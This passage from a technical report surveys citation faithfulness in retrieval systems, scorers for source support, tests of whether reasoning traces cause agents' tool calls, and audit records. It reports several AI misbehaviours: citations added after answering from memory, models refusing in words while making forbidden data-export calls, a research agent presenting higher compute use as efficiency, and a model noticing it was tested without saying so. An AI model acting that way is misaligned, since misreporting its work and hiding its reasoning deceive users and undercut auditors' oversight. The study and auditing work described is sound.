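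Suppose a system gives a year for the opening of Achebe's university and cites passage 1. The properties can come apart in several ways:

| What happened | True | Grounded | Citation correct | Citation faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model remembered 1948. Passage 1 is Achebe's biography, and no retrieved text gives the year. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model read 1948 in passage 2 but cited passage 1, which lacks it. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
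| Passage 1 wrongly gives 1952, and the model repeated it. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model remembered 1948, wrote it, and then cited passage 1, which happens to give the same year. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The citation in the first row does not support the answer. Wallat and colleagues call the behavior in the last row post-rationalization. The model's output there is identical to that of a model that read the year in passage 1, and a reader who opens the passage will find the year. But if a company later changes the refund limit in its manual, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old limit while citing the new manual.

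A real case resembles the third row. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, in a prompt dated August 8, 2026. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results, answered yes, and cited an article on PayPal's own site. The article supported the claim but was out of date, because Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on March 1. Luna may also have learned from its training data that Chriss was chief executive, so the output doesn't show whether the answer came from the article or from training.

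These properties apply to individual claims, and a sentence may contain several. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of a sentence that says a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The cited source supports only the claim about the hub. The model added the claim about the switch from memory, and the single citation at the end makes both claims appear supported.

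### Checking whether a passage supports a claim

The usual automatic check for groundedness and citation correctness is an entailment model, a neural network trained to estimate whether one text implies another. The model takes the passage and the claim and returns a score. For a whole report, citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision is, roughly, the share of citations that support the claim they accompany.

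*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compares eight automatic scorers with human labels. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows four of the scorers. BERTScore compares the embeddings of words in two texts, and MiniCheck is a model built to check claims against documents.

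| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | General entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The general entailment model was the best scorer on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, and doubling the amount of text it could read didn't help. Long answers alone can't be the cause, because it did best on HAGRID. However, HAGRID's evidence consists of short quotes, while LFQA's passages run to about 320 words. A developer who chose the scorer with the best average on the other three datasets in the main test would have chosen this model for LFQA, the only one where it failed.

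A large language model can act as the judge instead. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four main datasets, at about 100 times the cost, though 15% of its judgments came back without a usable score. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.7. Kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels, so a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first one is right.

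Human labels contain mistakes too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on 45 systems' answers to 36 topics. The human judges and GPT-4o disagreed mainly about partial support. Another person carefully rechecked disputed cases, and both that person and a second model, Llama-3.1, agreed more often with GPT-4o than with the original human judge.

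Agreement between a model and human judges can be much higher when the question is narrow. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), a model judged whether research reports had adopted a specified false conclusion from misleading documents, and it agreed with the human verdict on 99.7% of 300 reports. A developer can't assume the same agreement for general checks of whether sources support claims, and should have people label a sample of the system's own claims before choosing a scorer.

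### Testing reliance by changing the source

A support check compares a finished answer with its cited source, so it can't show whether the model used the source to write the answer. Researchers test this property, called faithfulness, by changing the sources and running the model again.

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalized citations in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to write cited answers. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions, using five retrieved Wikipedia passages. The researchers took a short phrase from each answer, typically two to four tokens, and appended it to a different document. If the model then cited that document for the phrase, they counted the citation as post-rationalized.

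The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The last figure is the source of the often-repeated "up to 57%" of unfaithful citations. It comes from one model whose input contained bait, and apparently counts only runs in which the model repeated the phrase, so it does not measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

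Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one run, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

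Citations for the tested claim moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. These rates are probably lower than 57% partly because the prompt allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one, while Command R+ could add a second. The models and the planted phrases also differed.

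Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model, including Search-R1, did no better. The test could probably have detected an improvement of about 7 points. The lack of improvement makes sense because the agents' training rewarded right answers and didn't reward accurate citations. But the researchers supplied the passages and didn't let the agents search, so the result may not carry over to normal use.

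The experiment shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have learned Ledger's name from the article and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, after the change, the cartoon passage contained part of the claim.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a model answers from memory. They replaced a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. In the Achebe example, every "1948" might become "1975". The model's answer would then show whether it used the passages (1975) or its memory (1948).

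The share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2% in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% in one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these claims still carried a citation. All six models are small and old by late 2026 standards.

The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures when a model rejects a suspicious source. The largest Qwen model often gave both dates and objected to the passage, which is arguably the best response.

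An entailment model could not distinguish claims made from memory from claims based on the passages, because it missed the wrong date in the claims from memory. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 cases from memory, compared with 96.5% of cited claims from the passages. A plain text search would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Abbas and colleagues instead explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote, so a support check passes. That can't explain this result, because they had removed the agreeing date from the passages, but it does apply to ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory often agree.

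Deleting a fact tests whether a model will report that its evidence is incomplete. In an example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), one passage names a museum's founder and another gives her birthplace. After the researchers removed the second passage, the agent correctly replied that the evidence didn't give her birthplace. Across four kinds of edit that changed the meaning of the evidence, the agent responded correctly 69% of the time. It kept its answer after 92% of edits that only reworded the evidence.

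### Citation errors in research systems

A citation must at least point to a page that exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses didn't load. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so the researchers counted them as invented.

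They call these estimates conservative, but a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would also count as invented. They report a higher rate for deep research agents (10.7%) than for models with ordinary search (4.8%). That difference comes from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3% and supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses. The other agent, OpenAI's, had a rate of only 3.5%.

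It is easy to make a model cite fewer invented web addresses. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking addresses, the share of cited addresses that didn't load fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of addresses, however. A harness can prevent invented addresses altogether by rejecting any address that its tools did not return during the run.

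A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For each of the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims, as judged by a language model.

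Onweller and colleagues call this measure factual accuracy, but it measures citation correctness. A true claim fails if it doesn't appear on the cited page. Their program also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, which may have lowered the scores by linking pages to claims they weren't meant to support.

As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute this to information overload, but they didn't hold the claims constant, and longer research may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support. Some of the samples also appear small. The scores for Opus at 50 calls, for example, would fit 30 supported claims out of 49. The fall for GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss, but its cause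 is uncertain.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors arise in three open-source research systems made of several agents. Searchers summarize pages, researchers combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For each faulty sentence, a program first compares the orchestrator's text with the notes it received. If the notes support the sentence and its citations are complete, the program moves back to the agent that wrote the notes and repeats the check until it finds an error or reaches a source page.

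The program distinguishes four errors. An agent can write something its input doesn't support, rely on input that has no citation, drop the citations, or keep too few of them. Hirsch and colleagues call the first error a hallucination, even when the claim is true. They ran 20 research tasks on each system.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
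|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

AI-Q's orchestrator caused most of the errors in the final reports, but only 30.9% of its own sampled sentences contained errors, compared with 70.8% for the researcher agent. Many of the researcher's errors may never have reached the report. The tracing method also favors attributing errors to the orchestrator, because it starts there and stops at the first error. If both agents mishandled a claim, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

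TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model than the other two orchestrators, often attached a precise, invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it. In the other systems, the orchestrator more often had support for a claim but dropped the citation. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the program's label matched the human label 76% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information. In the other, they gave it extracts from the source pages instead of the researchers' notes. Citation recall rose from about 64.5% to just under 70% with each change, with no clear change in report quality. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the gain could be chance, but both changes are easy enough to try anyway.

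### From retrieving to being right

Retrieval makes an answer factual only if four conditions hold: the search found a passage with the answer, the model read it, the claim follows from it, and the passage is true. If each condition held 90% of the time when the earlier ones did, all four would hold about 66% of the time. When one fails, the answer could still be right by luck or from the model's memory, but not because of the retrieval.

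Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, separated the first three premises. Each model first answered the same 830 hard questions that Qi Liu and colleagues used, without evidence. The researchers then put one of the model's wrong answers into the conversation as its previous reply and tested whether the model would correct it when given evidence.

Finding more evidence did little by itself to improve accuracy. When each search returned 20 results instead of 5, the share of answer-containing documents found by two agents that started with a wrong belief rose by 8.6 percentage points. Their accuracy rose by an estimated 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

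The second premise often failed because the agents didn't open the right page. In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per agent, the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, where the agent could see its title and a short preview. Nemotron, an Nvidia model, opened a source with the decisive passage in 38% of runs without the wrong belief and 46% with it. Qwen3.5 did so in 40% of runs without the belief and 36% with it.

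Putting the decisive passage directly into the context made a much larger difference. Compared with an uninformative passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less partly because, in 19 of 51 runs, it searched until it reached the limit and returned no answer, even though it had the passage from the start. When it gave an answer the scoring program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases.

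Walters and colleagues found the same problem with facts that had changed after the models' training. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its runs with its normal web search. In a controlled test of seven model configurations, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had read only the search previews, and 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. The models chose when to open pages, so the questions in the two groups may have differed.

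In a test on 50 claims about sports, gemma-4-31b accepted an outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the relevant page in the search results, and never when the researchers put the same page in its prompt. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its prompt, down from 16 when it had to search.

A wrong answer earlier in the conversation can make a model more likely to answer incorrectly, even when it has passages that contain the right answer. In their largest experiment, Pagadala and colleagues removed the search tools and supplied such passages. Nemotron answered 73.2% of the questions correctly with no previous reply in the conversation, 57.2% after a confident wrong reply, and 40.3% when the user insisted on the wrong answer. The user's insistence also lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%, but that model declined to answer more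 often than it repeated the error. Accuracy for Qwen3.5 and Gemma fell by at most 3.5 percentage points in either condition.

The ReAct experiments give the third premise some support, since hallucination explained none of the sampled failures when the model used search. But a model can still misread a passage, or let it override a correct answer from memory, as some models did in the chemistry test.

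In the PayPal case, the fourth premise failed. The article supported the claim, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. Finding it required a more recent source, which the model could have looked for with a second search.

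## Whether a reasoning trace explains the answer

In the PayPal case, a reader could open the cited article but couldn't tell whether the model had used it or had remembered the name. A reasoning trace seems to show which happened, because the model writes down what it is looking for and what it has found. Yao and colleagues presented this as an advantage of ReAct, arguing that people can distinguish what the model remembered from what it looked up, and can read the trace to "understand the decision basis of model actions".

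If they are right, an outsider can audit an answer by reading the trace. That argument has four premises:

1. The record contains every step that affected the answer.
2. The thoughts give the real reasons for the tool calls.
3. The answer rests on the observations in the record.
4. A reader can check all of this at a bearable cost.

Whether the record is complete and easy to check depends mostly on what the system stores. Researchers have tested whether the thoughts give the real reasons and whether the answer is based on the observations, both of which depend on the model.

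A trace is faithful if it reflects what produced the tool calls and the answer. In the supplier run, the model wrote that the question was about suppliers belonging to the named firms, and then queried the ownership graph. If that thought caused the query, a different thought should have led to a different call. But the model might have queried the graph anyway, because the database had returned nothing and the graph was the only tool it hadn't tried.

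### Three links in a search run

*Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides a search agent's trace into three links and scores each from 0 to 1.

- **Thought to search:** the query is a reasonable response to the thought before it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this.
- **Information to thought:** the thought after a search uses what the search returned. The same judge rejected thoughts that ignored the text, contradicted it or made claims it didn't support.
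- **Thought to answer:** the last thought supports the final answer. A program checked whether the answer appeared in that thought.

In the Achebe example, the thought "He studied at University College, Ibadan, so I need its opening date" draws on the biography and leads naturally to the next query. If the last thought is "It opened in 1948" and the answer is "1948", the answer also follows from the thought before it.

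The table shows results on Natural Questions for models trained to search with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Exact match | Thought to search | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| ReSearch | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
| DeSA | 0.468 | 0.627 | 0.255 | 0.575 |

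The two Search-R1 variants started from the same model, but training also rewarded the second for following the required format. Their accuracy is almost equal, yet the second variant's thoughts rarely connect the evidence to the answer. If the scores cover the same runs, at least 45% of its runs ended with a correct answer that did not appear in the last thought. A developer therefore can't judge from accuracy whether the trace is useful to a reader.

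Despite the low scores, the second variant's answers may well rest on the documents it retrieved, but its thoughts don't show how. After a search, it often wrote only what it still had to find, such as the name of the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and searched again. When it reached the limit on searches, the program forced it to answer. The retrieved text was still in the context, so the model could take the name from there without ever writing it in a thought.

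The thought-to-answer score is also strict, because it is based only on the last thought. A model could find the answer, write it down, search once more to confirm it, and still score 0 if its last thought didn't repeat the answer. The scores also depend on the judge. For information to thought, Claude gave the second variant 0.241, while a smaller model that Zhou and colleagues trained to imitate Claude's judgments gave it 0.339. The gap between the variants was large with either judge.

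### Rewarding a better trace

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a method called VERITAS, which adds two of these links to the reward:

$$\mathcal R=\mathcal R_{\text{EM}}+0.05\,\mathcal R_{\text{info-think}}+0.02\,\mathcal R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

$\mathcal R_{\text{EM}}$ is the usual reward for a correct answer. The added reward for the trace doesn't cover the link from thought to search because that link was already strong. A perfect trace adds at most 0.07 to the total reward, so a correct answer still counts for far more.

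Calling Claude for every training run would have been too slow and expensive, so the smaller model judged the information-to-thought link. One researcher labeled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the model on 91. Training rewarded only correct answers at first, then phased in the other reward terms. The scores below are averages over seven question sets.

| Training | Exact match | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
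|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| VERITAS, both trace rewards | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |
| VERITAS, information to thought only | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| The same, rewarded from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | not reported |

The traces improved and accuracy rose slightly, so rewarding the trace at least didn't reduce accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that more faithful thinking helps the model find the right answer. The model with the highest information-to-thought score was barely more accurate than the original. Accuracy rose most on the 2Wiki dataset, from 0.381 to 0.423, but the information-to-thought score there hardly changed (0.349 to 0.354).

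The smaller model both supplied the reward during training and scored the finished agent, so some of the improvement may come from the agent learning to write what this particular model rewards.

### Coherence and cause

All three scores measure whether the parts of the trace fit together, not whether a thought caused the call that followed it. Once Achebe's biography is in the context, the model is likely to search for the opening date of University College, Ibadan, whether or not it first writes that it needs the date. The biography may therefore have caused both the thought and the search.

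An incoherent trace is more informative than a coherent one. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) includes a checklist that a judge uses to compare the model's stated intention with its tool call. The model may name one tool and call another, use different arguments from those it stated, or never make the call. Any of these mismatches shows that the stated intention is a poor guide to what the model did.

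Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found an extreme form of this mismatch between a model's reply and its calls. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it was querying patient records and exporting a document. Even when told to check that each call was appropriate, six models refused in words but made a forbidden call in a total of 219 cases. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke such calls, so the count doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

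Testing for cause requires an intervention. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) states the criterion clearly: if someone changes the reasoning, the final prediction should change accordingly. For a tool call $a$, a history $h$ and a thought $z$, the test compares

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z)\quad\text{with}\quad\pi_\theta(a\mid h,z')$$

where $z'$ is an altered thought or no thought at all. The history stays the same, so any difference in the probability of the call comes from the thought.

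A model's next tool call is a matter of probability, so a single rerun can mislead. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that fixed a model's first thought and sampled what came next 16 times. The resulting tool calls differed in purpose, so the thought left some of the choice open. If an auditor deletes a thought and the next call changes, the call might have changed even with the thought left in.

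### Swapping and editing thoughts

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports the most careful test of this kind on a tool-using agent. The agent had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. It saw the state of every lock at the start. Later messages said that a file's lock had switched but didn't give its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history.

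The experiment used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. The model wrote its reasoning for each history, and the reasoning was then swapped within each pair. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 114, in which Qwen3-8B moved the file.

| | Reasoning written for a locked file | Reasoning written for an unlocked file |
|---|---|---|
| The file is locked | 0 | 43 |
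| The file is unlocked | at most 2 | 45 |

Qwen3-8B did what the reasoning implied, even when the history in its context contradicted that reasoning, which is strong evidence that the written text controlled the action. Qwen3.5-9B behaved much the same way. When the file's lock had switched once since the start, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved the file after reasoning in either case.

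The reason stated in a trace may matter less than its conclusion. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about the lock, the model changed its move in just one pair. It apparently followed the plan at the end of the trace, which they had left unchanged. The belief about the lock could still have led to the move by producing that plan, because the model wrote the plan before the researchers edited the sentences.

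In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did a similar swap with gpt-oss-20b, which had to navigate a small grid to a goal. They gave the model the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, then forced it to choose a direction. The model gave an average probability of 60 to 67% to the direction from the decision that supplied the reasoning, compared with 13 to 17% for the direction from the decision that supplied the grid. Adding a single sentence that recommended the model's second choice also usually changed its preference, but less often when it already strongly favored its first choice.

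They also forced a choice at many points within the model's reasoning. The option it preferred stopped changing about halfway through the trace (median 49%), but the model kept writing as though it were still deciding. When it did state a decision, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

These two findings are compatible because new text can redirect the model late in its reasoning, even though the text it would normally write at that stage mostly doesn't. An auditor can't tell from the full trace where the reasoning stopped affecting the outcome.

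A change in action after a thought is deleted is weaker evidence than a change after the thought is swapped for a different one. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports an experiment on a robot controlled by a model that reasons in words. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of the actions, and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%. But none of the changes to the reasoning had a detectable effect on how close the gripper came to its target. The model was sensitive to unusual input, which doesn't show that it acted on what the words meant. Mouseli and Moayedi controlled for this by replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots. Qwen3-8B then broke the rules in 47% of its attempted moves, compared with 6% when it had its own reasoning.

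An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the model ignored its reasoning. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first step of GPT-4o's reasoning with a contradictory one and had the model continue. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of math cases. Khanzadeh describes the reasoning on factual questions as theater. In many runs, however, the model corrected the planted error in a later step, and if a reader can see that correction, the trace explains the unchanged answer quite well. The percentages deserve little weight, because the agent used no tools and the paper gives the size of the test as both 500 queries and 30 traces.

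### Decisions before the first thought

A model might settle on a tool call before it writes anything. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on two benchmarks with probes of two models' internal activity. Just before the reasoning began, a probe could predict whether the model would call a tool, and its AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

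Being able to predict a decision doesn't mean the model has already made it. Many of the requests plainly called for a tool or came with no suitable one. A probe that recognized such requests would predict the outcome well even if the model reached its decision by reasoning.

The researchers therefore tried to change the decision directly. They computed the average internal activity before runs with a tool call, $\mu_+$, and before runs without one, $\mu_-$, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity $\mathbf h$:

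$$\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+\alpha(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative one away from it. At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated task, used as a control, reversed none.

In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Normally, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. After an intervention changed its activations, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. The intervention caused the call, and the trace gave a poor argument for it. In a comparable test on one benchmark, two judge models classified 58 reversed decisions the same way, and in 53 of them the model had invented facts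 or intentions to support the call.

This shows that a trace can give a made-up reason for a call, but not that the reasoning had no effect. The researchers applied the push throughout the model's writing, so the push could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the call. Qwen3-4B was easier to redirect with reasoning turned on. The strongest push towards a call reversed 62% of its decisions with reasoning and 29% without, which suggests that part of the effect came through the reasoning.

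*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that how early a tool-use mistake can be predicted depends on the kind of mistake. The paper measures prediction with average precision, which is 1 when a detector ranks every real case above all the others. For needless tool calls by Qwen3-4B, average precision was 0.083 before the reasoning and 0.676 at the end, so the model seems to have settled on many of these calls while reasoning. For calls that the model should have made but didn't, it was between 0.81 and 0.93 before the reasoning, across the Qwen3 models tested. A trace may therefore be more useful for explaining why an agent searched too much than why it didn't search at all.

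### Changing what a tool returned

Testing whether an answer depends on the observations requires changing them. Abbas and colleagues altered dates in the observations and found that some models kept answering from memory. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted whole documents but did not control for the effect of shortening the input.

*CUE-R* (2026) describes a set of edits that helps separate that effect from the loss of evidence. One edit removes a passage. Another replaces it with a passage of similar length on the same topic that doesn't support the answer. A third adds a second copy of the passage, which increases the amount of text without adding information. So far, the method has been tried only on systems that search once, so the edits had no later query to affect.

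In *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026), researchers intervened at one step partway through each of 55 search tasks, giving the agent better evidence from pages it had already retrieved. They compared the result with a continuation from the same point without the change. In 30 of the tasks, the agent's original observation had contained none of the relevant evidence. With the evidence supplied, the agent solved 24 of those 30, compared with 19 without it, and the average number of further searches fell from about 10.7 to 3.9.

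The agent evidently responded to what it read in many of these runs. But the five extra right answers all came from one of the two groups of tasks, and the drop in searches across all 55 tasks could be due to chance. A better average also doesn't show that a particular answer depended on a particular observation. To show that, an auditor has to change the observation in that run and repeat the run several times. Testing six thoughts and five observations ten times each would take 110 reruns for a single answer, plus any unedited runs for comparison.

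### Where a trace is still good evidence

A trace can be useful without fully explaining the answer, and how faithful it needs to be depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking the supplier answer needs to confirm that the notices name the three firms, that the graph lists the subsidiaries, and that the payments match. They can use the thoughts to find the relevant observations and check each point against those, whether or not the thought about ownership caused the graph query.

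Predicting whether the system will account for subsidiaries next time requires knowing what actually caused the model to query the graph. A coherent trace from one run can't rule out that the model queried it only because no other tool was left, in which case it may skip the graph when another tool is available.

A reasoning trace is stronger evidence when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. If a model writes that no document gives the year and that it will use 1948 from memory, the reader has good reason to distrust a citation for that year. But a model may also use its memory without writing that it did.

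Traces are most informative when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps. In the file experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, 22.8% of the moves Qwen3-8B attempted involved locked files when it answered directly, compared with about 2% when it reasoned first. Even an accurate table of all the locks didn't replace the reasoning, so the written steps did more than remind the model of the facts. When an action depends on such steps, a mistake in them is likely to be the cause of a wrong action.

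For retrieval, this gives more reason to trust a trace when the model combines several results, for example to work out who owned a supplier after a series of sales, than when it does a simple lookup that it could have done without writing a thought first. Developers can check which case applies by trying swaps on a sample of their own system's runs. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence always test whether the traces are faithful and report the result.

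### Hidden and summarized reasoning

Many products don't let users read the full trace. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary and hid the original reasoning. Cartagena and Teixeira could examine reasoning traces from only two of their six models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A summary can be unfaithful even if the trace behind it is faithful. A summary of the supplier run might read "Identified the firms' subsidiaries and checked payments", which is accurate but leaves out the failed query for payments to the parent firms, the step a reviewer would most want to see. A summary could also omit that the model guessed or reversed an earlier conclusion. Outsiders can't swap or edit parts of a trace they can't see, so they have to rely on the provider's account of how well the summary matches it.

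The full text of a reasoning trace may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is therefore working on ways to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used one such method and found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized it was being tested but had not written this down.

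An outside auditor usually has no access to a model's internal activity either. But the queries and results pass through the harness, which can store exact copies of them even when the provider hides the entire reasoning trace.

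## What a run record must contain

A run record is the stored account that lets other people reconstruct and check a run. Its core is exact copies of the queries and results. An answer is auditable only if the record covers every step that affected it and an outsider can check the record without too much effort or expense. These requirements conflict to some extent, because anything a developer adds to the record also has to be stored, protected and read.

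### Logs, provenance graphs and claim-level links

Developers may use "audit trail" to mean any of three different records. The table shows what each might contain about Brightcell, one of the subsidiaries in the supplier example.

| Record | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | Step 5: database query for 2025 payments, two rows | What ran, and when? |
| Provenance graph | The payment query used the name "Brightcell", which came from the ownership query, which used the name "Calder Holdings", which came from notices 11–14 | Where did this data come from? |
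| Claim-level link | "Calder Holdings owns Brightcell": one edge in the ownership result supports this | What supports this sentence? |

The best-known standard for provenance is W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. It describes entities (pieces of data), activities that use and generate them, and agents (the people or programs responsible). A reader can follow these relations backward from the €85,500 through the payment query and the ownership graph to the recall notices.

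Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that neither logs nor PROV graphs are enough, because a reader wants to know what supports a particular claim. They cite an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana. The agent was asked to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Its method used 23% more computation, but its paper presented the gain in accuracy as improved efficiency. The evaluators spent hours with the code and logs to work this out. The logs contained the evidence, but nothing connected the efficiency claim to the measurement that contradicted it.

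A record made up only of claim-level links would omit results that influenced the answer but don't support any claim in it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two roles, influence and support. In step 3 of the supplier run, the database returned no payments to the parent firms. That result apparently led the model to look up subsidiaries, but it supports nothing in the final answer. If the record left it out, a reviewer would not know how close the system came to answering "none".

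An entry's reliability also depends on who or what wrote it. The harness can automatically record that a query returned two rows, but a person or a model has to judge whether a passage supports a sentence, and automatic judges often disagree with people. Rasheed and colleagues also want the graph to include the model's inferences, labeled as deduction, induction or synthesis. If the model supplies those labels, they are no more reliable than its reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues sensibly propose marking every relation with how it was produced, so that an auditor can tell a fact the harness recorded from a model's account of itself.

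### Reconstructing one run

The table lists what an auditor needs to reconstruct the supplier run, and what could go wrong if an item were missing.

| Item | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | A provider may have updated the model behind the same name. |
| Full prompt, including tool descriptions | The auditor can't tell whether the database description warned that payments are filed under subsidiaries. |
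| Versions of tools and data | The ownership graph may have gained a subsidiary for Pellam Ltd since the run. |
| Arguments of each call | "0 rows" means little without the names in the query. |
| Full observations, as returned | A summary may drop the words "1–10 of 14". |
| Results the model received but didn't use | Fenwick Rubber belongs to Norvik Group but doesn't appear in the answer. |
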